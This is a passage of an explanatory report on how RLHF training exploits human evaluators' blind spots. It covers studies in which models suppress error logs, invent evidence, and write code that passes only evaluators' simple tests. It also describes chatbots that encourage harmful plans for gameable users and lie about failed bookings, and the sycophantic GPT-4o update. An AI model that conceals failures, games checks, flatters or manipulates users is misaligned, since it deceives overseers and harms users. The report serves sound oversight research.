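| Stops | 1.0 | −0.2 | −4.4 |
| Tries, and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries, and suppresses any error | 3.0 | 5.4 | 3.3 |

If an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a short log conceals a failure, suppressing errors looks best, so RLHF trains the system to do it. Honest logging looks better only if the evaluator puts that chance above five in six (about 83%). Even an evaluator who was 80% sure would still reward concealment, because a probable failure looks slightly better than a certain one.

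High suspicion can also cause harm. Suppose attempts succeed only one time in ten, so the system should stop after the driver. At 90% suspicion, the evaluator takes stopping as a sign of a hidden failure. RLHF then teaches the system to make an attempt that will probably fail, because the error message in the log would show that it hid nothing.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues give both failures a formal definition. Let $J$ be the average true value of a system's behaviour and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average apparent value. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates what happened, and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

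$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

Compared with some reference behaviour, a system shows *deceptive inflation* if $E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher, which means that the evaluator overestimates it more and it looks better. Suppressing errors is an example. A system shows *overjustification* if $E^-$ and $J$ are both lower, which means that the evaluator underestimates it less but its real value is lower. This happens when the system makes a doomed attempt to dispel suspicion. Neither definition requires intent.

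Their central theorem is that at least one of the two must occur whenever RLHF goes wrong in this setting. It compares the behaviour that looks best with the behaviour that is best, assuming that these differ and that the same state always produces the same observation. The proof follows almost directly from the equation. The behaviour that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $J$, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. That can happen only if $E^+$ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or $E^-$ is lower, which is overjustification.

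This can happen even to a careful, competent evaluator. The evaluator in the log example weighs every possibility and calculates the average correctly. Their 20% suspicion may even be accurate at the start of training, when the system rarely suppresses errors, but it becomes outdated as training makes suppression common. The mismatch would disappear if a perfectly rational evaluator always knew exactly how the current system behaves. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic, and an evaluator who knew that much could rate the system without looking at the log.

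Choosing a better level of suspicion doesn't always help either. In another of their examples, a failure leaves an error message, but a success leaves no trace unless the system produces a long log. The user would rather the system attempt the task without the log. But skipping the task always looks better than attempting it without a log, because a success then looks the same as a skipped task and a failure looks worse. The system therefore learns to skip the task if the evaluator is trusting, and to produce long logs if the evaluator is suspicious.

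These examples are deliberately simple, and the paper's experiments used simulated evaluators. They show that RLHF can fail this way even when evaluators reason faultlessly, but not how often this happens with real people. Real evaluators don't calculate averages over every possible state of a computer, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

### Hiring specialists

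The obvious remedy for missing expertise is to hire experts, which raised accuracy on GPQA from 34% to between 65% and 74%. But experts are expensive. According to the post for NYU, the dataset cost about $120,000, and experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. At that rate, a 15-minute check costs about $25, compared with the 73 cents that Pang and colleagues paid for an unhurried answer about a story. Money doesn't fully solve the problem, because the people with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs already.

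Specialists can also fail to use what they know. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts judged a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. Only one set out to check whether its citations were correct, while the others came across wrong citations by accident. Several specialists may find more problems than one, though each adds to the cost. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts who read research papers on microbes and cancer generally named different, complementary limitations.

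### Critiques written by a model

Confirming an error usually takes less knowledge than finding it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in summaries. One summary in their data said that a story about a quiet king was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting is a video game. A reader who had missed this can confirm it in seconds, because the story's last line names the king as "Minecraft Steve".

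With such critiques, people found about 50% more flaws. In summaries that other people had written to mislead, they found the intended flaws 50% more often. These gains are relative, so someone who caught 40 of 100 planted flaws without critiques would catch 60 with them and still miss 40. The models also seemed to detect flaws that their critiques left out, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models.

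McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code with a model called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could tell which critiques had found them. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors who reviewed code for a living. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated flawless. In 24% of the cases where it flagged a problem, a contractor agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor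 gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

The drawback is that the critic also invents bugs. The researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

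A larger $\lambda$ favours critiques that raise more points, so they catch more real bugs but also report more false ones. This is like lowering an evaluator's threshold for flagging an answer. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for RLHF. Adding a person improved the trade-off. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and they reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone, mostly because they deleted some of its comments. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own.

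So the person mainly contributed by recognising false criticism, which can also require expertise. A reviewer who doesn't know a library may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint about it is true. The experiments also used short programs, while a bug in a real project can span many files.

Models and people still seem to miss different errors. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, a human evaluator found four errors in how papers presented their results. GPT-5 caught only one of these, a miscalculated percentage, but found three errors that the human had missed. The counts are tiny and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but the result is some evidence for using both a human and a model.

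### Showing evaluators more

A critic that reads only the question and the answer can't report an error message that was never logged. Evaluators who lack information need better access to the work, which can improve their accuracy. On the story questions in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, readers with five minutes closed more than half of the accuracy gap between them and unhurried readers when a model helped them find the relevant passages.

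More access means more to read, however, and evaluators with only a few minutes may leave most of it unread.

When full access is impossible, Lang and colleagues suggest adjusting the training to account for what the evaluator could see. In four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF had learned the wrong behaviour, the adjusted version learned the right one in three, though one of those successes was luck. The method requires the probabilities the evaluator assigns to what they couldn't see, which no company knows. Small errors in these probabilities do limited damage if the feedback is otherwise informative enough.

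Sometimes the information an evaluator needs is missing from the log. When the second program in the log example installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the system had switched off error messages. However many comparisons a company collects, feedback based on logs can't show how much the user would mind the messages being switched off. Lang and colleagues mention one way around this: combining many cheap judgements of partial views with a few expensive judgements of everything that happened. Here, someone would occasionally have to inspect the computer to see which commands the system ran.

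## How training comes to exploit an evaluator's weak points

If an evaluator misses one error in five, and the errors occur more or less at random, a company can estimate the damage and plan for it. But training a model on the evaluator's verdicts changes which errors the model makes.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how each step of ChatGPT's training makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Responses vary partly by chance, so one may skip a step and another may state a guess as fact. If an evaluator misses a mistake and approves the response, training makes similar responses more likely, just as it would for a correct one.

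For this process to work, the model only has to occasionally produce the kind of error that the evaluator misses. It needs no information about who the evaluator is, what they tend to overlook, or even whether its own answer is wrong.

### Two styles of answer

Suppose a model answers questions in two styles. Its plain answers are right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are easy to see, so the evaluator accepts only 20% of the wrong ones. Its polished answers are right 60% of the time, but their mistakes are hard to see, so the evaluator accepts 60% of the wrong ones. The evaluator accepts 90% of the right answers in both styles.

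If a share $p$ of the answers is right, and the evaluator accepts a share $t$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, they approve

$$p \times t + (1 - p) \times f$$

of all answers. That comes to 69% of plain answers and 78% of polished ones, so the less accurate style wins more approval. Now suppose that polished answers start out rare, and that in each round of training the two styles grow or shrink in proportion to their approval rates. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they push in the same direction.

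| | Share of polished answers | Right answers | Approved answers | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 69% | 70% | 25% |
| After 18 rounds | 50% | 65% | 74% | 43% |
| After 36 rounds | 90% | 61% | 77% | 57% |

The company sees approval rise by seven points while accuracy falls by eight. Only the mix of answers has changed, since the evaluator is no more tired or careless than at the start and judges each style exactly as before. This could happen even if the evaluator knew far more about the subject than the model does, because their knowledge affects the result only through the shares of right and wrong answers they accept.

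The damage comes from the difference between the two false acceptance rates. An evaluator who accepted 60% of wrong answers in both styles would catch fewer errors than the first evaluator but would train the model better. They would approve 81% of plain answers and 78% of polished ones, so training would favour the plain style.

A modest change in evaluation conditions can also reverse the result. The evaluator approves the two styles equally often when it accepts 37.5% of wrong polished answers. If a few extra minutes per answer cut that rate from 60% to 30%, the evaluator would approve only 66% of polished answers, and training would make them rarer. But a real model can write in many styles, and an evaluator who learns to catch errors in one may still miss them in another.

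### A beginner that beats a champion

A Go program that plays like a beginner can beat one that plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games at a setting where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

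The opponent plays Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, on a public Go server where it played over 2,300 games. It beats KataGo by steering the game into a rare kind of position that KataGo misjudges but most amateurs would handle easily. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of such a game, and often collapses only one move before the decisive loss.

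These players cannot be ranked on a single scale of ability, because the opponent beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the opponent. Anyone who knew only the two programs' average strength would have predicted that KataGo would win every game.

More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when given about 2,400 times as much search per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. Limited search time therefore explains only part of its weakness.

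Training against the known trick didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to resist an attacker and training the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defence, won 81% of its games against it with a variation on the same trick. The new attacker did less well when KataGo searched more.

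The comparison fails because human evaluators differ from KataGo in several ways. KataGo stayed fixed while the opponent trained against it, and the opponent could query KataGo's network about any position without limit. A company can't put a million questions to one evaluator. People also grow suspicious, talk to each other and learn. Tseng and colleagues point out that people can easily explain to novices how to defend against the trick, whereas KataGo was still vulnerable to other versions of it after training on one.

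A reward model is more like KataGo than a person is. It usually stays fixed while the system trains against it, and it answers as many queries as the training needs. The Go results are therefore better evidence about reward models than about people. They show that a system can exploit another without being better overall. But a system trained against a reward model has to find mistakes that the reward model and people both make if its errors are to get past people too.

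### Readers with three minutes, programmers with ten

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with real evaluators. They trained two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). One answered questions about QuALITY passages by choosing between the right option and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. The other wrote programs for APPS, a benchmark of programming problems. QuALITY supplied the gold labels for the answers, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

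The reading model was trained in two versions. The task-specific version used a reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY passages. The general version used one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots.

For programs, the researchers used a simple rule instead of a reward model. In a pilot, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. People's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the rule's verdicts, 0.63 with one another's, and only 0.49 with whether the program was actually correct.

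Then people judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 readers were experienced, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes for each answer, with the passage on screen. The 10 programmers studied computer science or electronic engineering, and had ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own test cases. The researchers had already removed candidates who did badly in a trial round, including some who seemed to have used ChatGPT. Readers earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers earned between $1 and $9, depending on whether they were right and how confident they said they were.

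| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three setups. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare errors on the same questions. Each story had two options, so an evaluator guessing at random would be wrong about half the time. After the task-specific training, the readers were wrong more often than that.

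In the task-specific setup, evaluators' approval rose by 6.0 points and their errors by 15.6. If the model's accuracy stayed the same, then for every 100 answers, evaluators accepted about 11 more wrong ones and rejected about 5 more right ones. They had therefore become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as more willing to approve. For programs, by the same calculation, nearly all of the increase in errors came from evaluators accepting wrong programs.

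Less effort doesn't explain the decline. Readers used their full three minutes before and after training. Programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. A few gullible people don't explain the result either, because the error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two story setups and for 90% of the programmers. But there were only ten programmers, and their result is only just statistically significant.

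### What made the errors harder to catch

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but more convincingly afterward. One answer about academic publishing came with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Some of the earlier arguments switched from defending one option to defending the other, which made their flaws easy to notice. The later ones tended to stick to one answer, and their logical gaps were subtler.

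The programming model learned to pass the tests that evaluators typically wrote. In one case, its program from before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test an evaluator tried. Its program from after training passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but passed every test the evaluator wrote. The programs written after training were also more tangled, with fewer of the small named parts that make code easy to follow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, the kind that the reward had trained the model to pass.

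Wen and colleagues also looked for signs of deception inside the programming model. They used a method that reads a network's internal activity, which had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. The method did little better than guessing on their own model. Perhaps the model had no plan to deceive, although a different method might have found one.

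As a control, the researchers trained models to give answers that were actually correct and had people judge 160 of the same questions. Accuracy rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than before. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore seems to have made the errors convincing. The reading model's explanations remained unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure, as might be expected when the reward depended only on the answer. The solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' study became hard to read for much the same reason.

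The study doesn't show which weakness made evaluators miss the errors, because the researchers varied neither the time limit nor the evaluators' skill. Three minutes is too short to read a passage, so time probably mattered for the stories. The cause is harder to guess for the programs, where the programmers may have needed another half hour, or more practice at thinking up difficult test cases. A second group judging the same outputs without a time limit would have shown how many of the errors were missed because of it.

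### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally wanted to build on this experiment, but when they reran it from the published code, they found two problems with the story task (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026).

The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was. The code also cut the stories to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of their average length, before showing them to the model in training. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

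Training could therefore do little to make the model more accurate, but it could still make its arguments more persuasive. In the rerun, the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the version with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 to handle longer texts. They also had the model give its reasoning before its answer. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

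In one further test, they kept the newer model and the other changes but removed the full story again. Accuracy stayed near chance, as they had expected, but the model no longer showed *reward hacking*, which they define as accuracy falling while reward rises. So the missing story explains why the model couldn't learn to be right, but it doesn't by itself explain why accuracy fell in the original setup. Their definition is also narrower than exploitation in general. A model that earned more reward through more convincing arguments, while its accuracy stayed at chance, would still be gaining approval without doing better work.

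For programs, they found that the code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. They did not test whether removing these limits would change the result. They repaired only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study.

The original team replied that the reward models were flawed by design, to imitate people who can't check a long text in the time they have. They said they had neither instructed the model to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. They conceded that leading AI companies may be able to train on long texts, but said many others still cut them short. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions none of this. They also point out that the human judges in the earlier debate study, whom the reward model was supposed to resemble,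 had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

The reply has some merit, since a reader with three minutes is somewhat like a reward model that doesn't have the story. But even a hurried reader can look up a quotation. The evaluators' haste also doesn't explain why the model in training lacked most of the story too, which a developer who wanted right answers would have tried to avoid.

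The critique does not dispute that human evaluators with the passage in front of them accepted many more of the wrong answers after the model was trained. That model was about as accurate as random guessing on two-option questions. This is good evidence that a model can learn to convince people without learning anything else useful.

In the story experiments, persuasion was almost the only way for the model to earn more reward, so the experiments can't show that ordinary RLHF produces this result. Once the repaired setup offered another way, accuracy improved a great deal. The repaired model was still wrong 28% of the time, and without a new human study it is unclear whether those remaining errors had become more convincing.

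The programming result is more convincing. The researchers deliberately based the reward on a shortcut that evaluators really took, checking programs with simple tests, and training produced programs that passed them. Before training, the model solved only about a third of the problems. If the length limits explain the tangled code, part of the effect would be an accident of the setup, but that would not as easily explain the programs' success on simple tests.

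### Targeting two users in a hundred

The models in these experiments had no information about the person who would judge them, but a chatbot trained on its users' ratings gets a good deal of information about each user from the conversation.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by language models. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist, about temptations such as drugs, theft or violence. Most users gave good ratings to sensible advice, but the rest, whom the researchers call "gameable", gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in.

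Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The gameable users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The result also held without such hints, as long as something else in the descriptions distinguished these users.

A calculation shows why training separates the two groups. Suppose ordinary users approve of 80% of sensible replies and 10% of encouraging ones, while gameable users approve of 10% of sensible replies and 80% of encouraging ones.

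| Chatbot's behaviour | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.4% |
| Advises everyone sensibly | 78.6% |
| Encourages only gameable users | 80.0% |

Treating the two groups differently earns only 1.4 points more than giving everyone sensible advice, but training pushes towards any behaviour that earns more. The company is unlikely to notice, since a person who read 100 random conversations would find about two bad ones on average. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than before training.

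In another setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking failed with an error message they couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had gone through. This resembles the hidden installation failure in Lang and colleagues' theory. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data. The chatbot no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

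Mixing in data from ordinary safety training also did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. But it did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which could make a harmful model look safe.

The study used only simulated users, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic. They also wrote the instructions that made some of these users reward bad advice, so the study can't show how many such people exist. That matters less because the effect doesn't need a large share of them, and it seems plausible that at least one user in fifty sometimes rewards a chatbot for agreeing with a bad idea. It is much less certain how reliably a chatbot could recognise these people from real conversations.

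Paid evaluators are harder to target because, as Williams and colleagues explain, a model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its output. It can therefore use only tactics that work on average across all evaluators. But working conditions can give evaluators a shared weakness that a model can exploit. If a company gives all its evaluators three minutes per answer, errors that take four minutes to find will get past most of them.

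A model can also have information about the state of the person evaluating it. A coding agent may have a record of how many requests its user has already approved in a session, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more requests. An agent trained on such approvals could in principle learn to make its doubtful requests late in a session. This is only a conjecture, and the experiments with simulated users couldn't have tested it, because their conversations lasted one or two exchanges.

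### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar but less extreme problem occurred in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's model at the time, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

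The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI finds these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it acknowledges that users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

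A thumbs-up records what someone thinks of a reply soon after reading it, before they can know whether the advice will turn out badly. Like the evaluator who sees only a log, these users lacked information, but the information they needed didn't exist yet. Reading the reply more slowly might have helped some of them recognise the flattery, but not foresee the outcome.

The checks before release partly shared the training's weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and measured their thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and use of the product, and the results looked good. But if people reward flattery, training on their ratings will produce it, and a trial that relies on their ratings will count it as an improvement. The company's automated test results also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases was designed to detect sycophancy.

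Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because trial users had liked it, and later called that decision wrong. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

This episode is weaker evidence about the mechanism than the experiments are. The explanation comes from OpenAI, the company responsible, which called it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI published no comparison between versions with and without the ratings signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that signal. There are also no gold labels from which to calculate a false acceptance rate. The episode does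 add a case in which real users' approval was a poor guide to quality in a commercial system, even after several kinds of testing.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would be willing to block a release over testers' doubts, even when trials with users look good. This would give more weight to people who judge under different conditions from ordinary users, but it will help only if they notice what users miss. In April, some of the expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style than about whether it agreed with users too readily.

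## Measuring the gap for each task and condition

A company needs gold labels to learn more than whether people like its model's replies. It also has to decide what to measure, because "capability gap" can refer to two quantities.

### Solving and judging

Take an evaluator $e$, a model $m$, a type of task $t$ and an evaluation condition $c$. The *solving gap* is the model's accuracy on the task minus the accuracy of the evaluator working alone in that condition:

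$$\text{solving gap} = A_m(t) - A_e(t, c)$$

It is positive when the model is ahead. Judging ability takes two numbers, the share of the model's right outputs that the evaluator accepts and the share of its wrong outputs that they accept:

$$T = P(e \text{ accepts} \mid \text{output is right}) \qquad F = P(e \text{ accepts} \mid \text{output is wrong})$$

$F$ is the false acceptance rate, and $T$ is the true acceptance rate. Researchers can measure $A_e$ without showing the evaluator any of the model's work. But $T$ and $F$ depend on the model's outputs as well as the evaluator, so they can change when the model changes.

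| | Model solves | Evaluator solves | Solving gap | $T$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku, five minutes each | 95% | 10% | +85 points | 98% | 2% |
| Grasping a ball, seen through one camera | 5% | 99% | −94 points | 85% | 90% |

The figures are invented, but both patterns are realistic. Few people can solve a hard Sudoku in five minutes, but almost anyone can check a completed grid in that time by looking for repeated digits. The model is much better at solving the puzzles, but the evaluator catches almost all of its wrong answers. In the robot hand task, the evaluator is much better at grasping but accepts fake grasps slightly more often than real ones. In both rows, the side that is better at the task is at a disadvantage when the evaluator judges the results.

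After the model's task-specific training, Wen and colleagues' story readers misjudged 58.5% of its answers, about half of which were right. This result is close to the second row. If exactly half of the answers were right, $T - F$ was about −17 points.

### Weaker judgement or a lower bar

A rise in $F$ can mean that an evaluator has become less able to tell right outputs from wrong ones, or just more willing to approve. *Signal detection theory*, the model of two overlapping bell curves that fatigue researchers use to separate these, turns $T$ and $F$ into a number for each. If the two curves are equally wide, the numbers are

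$$d' = Z(T) - Z(F) \qquad k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(T) + Z(F)]$$

$Z$ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so $Z(50\%)$ is 0 and $Z(84\%)$ is about 1. The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and an evaluator who can't tell right from wrong has a $d'$ of 0. The bias $k$ gives the position of the threshold, and is positive for an evaluator who leans towards accepting and negative for one who leans towards rejecting.

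Suppose one evaluator judges 100 right and 100 wrong answers in each of three conditions.

| Condition | $T$ | $F$ | Correct verdicts | $d'$ | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An hour per answer, rested | 90% | 20% | 85% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Three minutes per answer, rested | 80% | 30% | 75% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| An hour per answer, late in a long session | 98% | 48% | 75% | 2.10 | 1.00 |

The time limit and the long session each lower accuracy by ten points, but in different ways. With three minutes, the evaluator is worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Late in the session, they can still tell them apart about as well as before, but they approve more answers. The first problem calls for more time and the second for a stricter threshold, and a company that recorded only accuracy couldn't tell which problem it had.

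*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes this point about language models that accept or reject another system's recommendations, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes it about people who work with AI assistance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also treats monitoring an AI system as signal detection. It lists too little attention, motivation and training as reasons people miss cues that something is wrong, and adds that the perceived downsides of errors and of intervening affect how people interpret the cues they notice.

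The same calculation works on Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, where people could follow or reject an assistant's advice. Without bonuses or feedback, people followed 87.6% of the right advice and 80.0% of the wrong advice, which gives a sensitivity of 0.31. With both bonuses and feedback, they followed 92.2% and 57.7%, and sensitivity rose to 1.22. Their bias towards accepting advice fell only from 1.00 to 0.81, so most of the improvement came from better telling good advice from bad. A sensitivity of 1.22 is still modest, because if half the answers were wrong, a person with that sensitivity would judge only 73% of them correctly, even with the best possible threshold.

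In the time-pressure study, sensitivity was 0.19 without a time limit and −0.14 with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. Both values are close to zero, and Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit changed how selectively people followed advice.

These values are rough. They pool many people, which usually makes sensitivity look lower than it is for a typical person, and they cover only the puzzles on which people chose to consult the assistant. In a small sample, an evaluator may also catch every error, and the formula then gives an infinite sensitivity. A common correction, used in *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), replaces a rate of 0 with $0.5/n$, where $n$ is the number of trials. An evaluator who accepted none of 20 wrong outputs would then count as having accepted 2.5% of them.

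### An ability that moves with the condition

For solving, the usual tool is *item response theory*, which test designers use to put people and questions on one scale. The probability that a person answers a question correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big) \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the person's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong people from weak ones. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. Reward models use the same curve, $\sigma$, to turn a difference in scores into a probability of preference.

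The formula allows $\theta$ to depend on the condition, although test designers normally treat it as a fixed property of the person, at least for the length of a test. Shaw and Nave's participants each solved one puzzle without the assistant, and the results show how much $\theta$ can change. The assistant was right on about half of the puzzles, so its $\theta$ is 0 if a typical puzzle has a difficulty of 0 and $a$ is 1.

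| Condition | Solved unaided | Solving gap | Implied $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | +17.4 points | −0.73 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | +3.1 points | −0.12 |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | +7.6 points | −0.31 |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | −14.2 points | +0.58 |

The assistant's ranking against people changes across the four rows. It clearly beats people who have 30 seconds, roughly ties with people who have no time limit, and loses to people who get bonuses and feedback.

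The two studies recruited separate samples, so rows from one aren't directly comparable with rows from the other. Study 2 tested some participants in a laboratory and others online, while everyone in Study 3 took part online. Even with no time limit, bonus or feedback, the two samples differed by 4.5 points. Comparisons within each study are safer because Shaw and Nave assigned people to conditions at random. In Study 3, changing the condition was enough to reverse the ranking.

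However, Shaw and Nave set the assistant's 50% accuracy themselves, so it doesn't reflect GPT-4o's real ability. A current model would presumably solve nearly all of these puzzles and lead in every row. The example shows that an ordinary change in working conditions can shift people's scores by more than 20 points, which reverses a ranking only if the two sides start fairly close.

Even the people who scored 14 points higher than the assistant on the puzzles accepted more than half of its wrong answers when they consulted it.

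If a condition shifts $\theta$ by the same amount on every task, one measurement is enough to predict the rest. Shaw and Nave's statistical model estimates the effect of the time limit at −0.63. If that shift holds for every task, someone who solves a puzzle half the time without a limit would solve it 35% of the time with 30 seconds, and someone who solves it 90% of the time would drop to 83%. But the shift often depends on the task. Ho and colleagues' bonuses helped with proofreading and did nothing for transcription, so a single shift for bonuses would have been wrong for one of them. Using a separate $\theta$ for each task and condition avoids this problem, but the model can't predict results for combinations that nobody has tested.

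The difficulty $b$ also depends on whose performance is used to estimate it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used a formula much like the one above to estimate the length of task that an AI agent can complete half the time. They based difficulty on the time skilled people needed, rather than on the agents' results. On a small set of real software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. The same agent might therefore be rated as able to handle three-hour tasks using contractors' times, but only ten-minute tasks using maintainers' times.

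### Short budgets and long ones

Time has been the most closely studied condition in comparisons between people and AI agents. RE-Bench, an early example published by Wijk and colleagues in 2024, has seven difficult machine learning research tasks, each designed to take eight hours. AI agents did better than human experts when both had little time, but the experts did better when both had a lot.

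*PaperBench* (2025) found the same pattern when it asked agents and people with PhDs in machine learning to reproduce the results of research papers. OpenAI's o1 was ahead at first, but its scores mostly stopped rising after the first hour. People started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook o1 after 24 hours.

Those models are long out of date, but some newer results look similar. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) recreated a programming contest in which entrants can keep improving their solutions for days, and compared two coding agents with people who had entered the original. The agents, tracked for up to 72 hours, improved quickly and then levelled off. People kept improving for days, and the ten best eventually overtook both agents.

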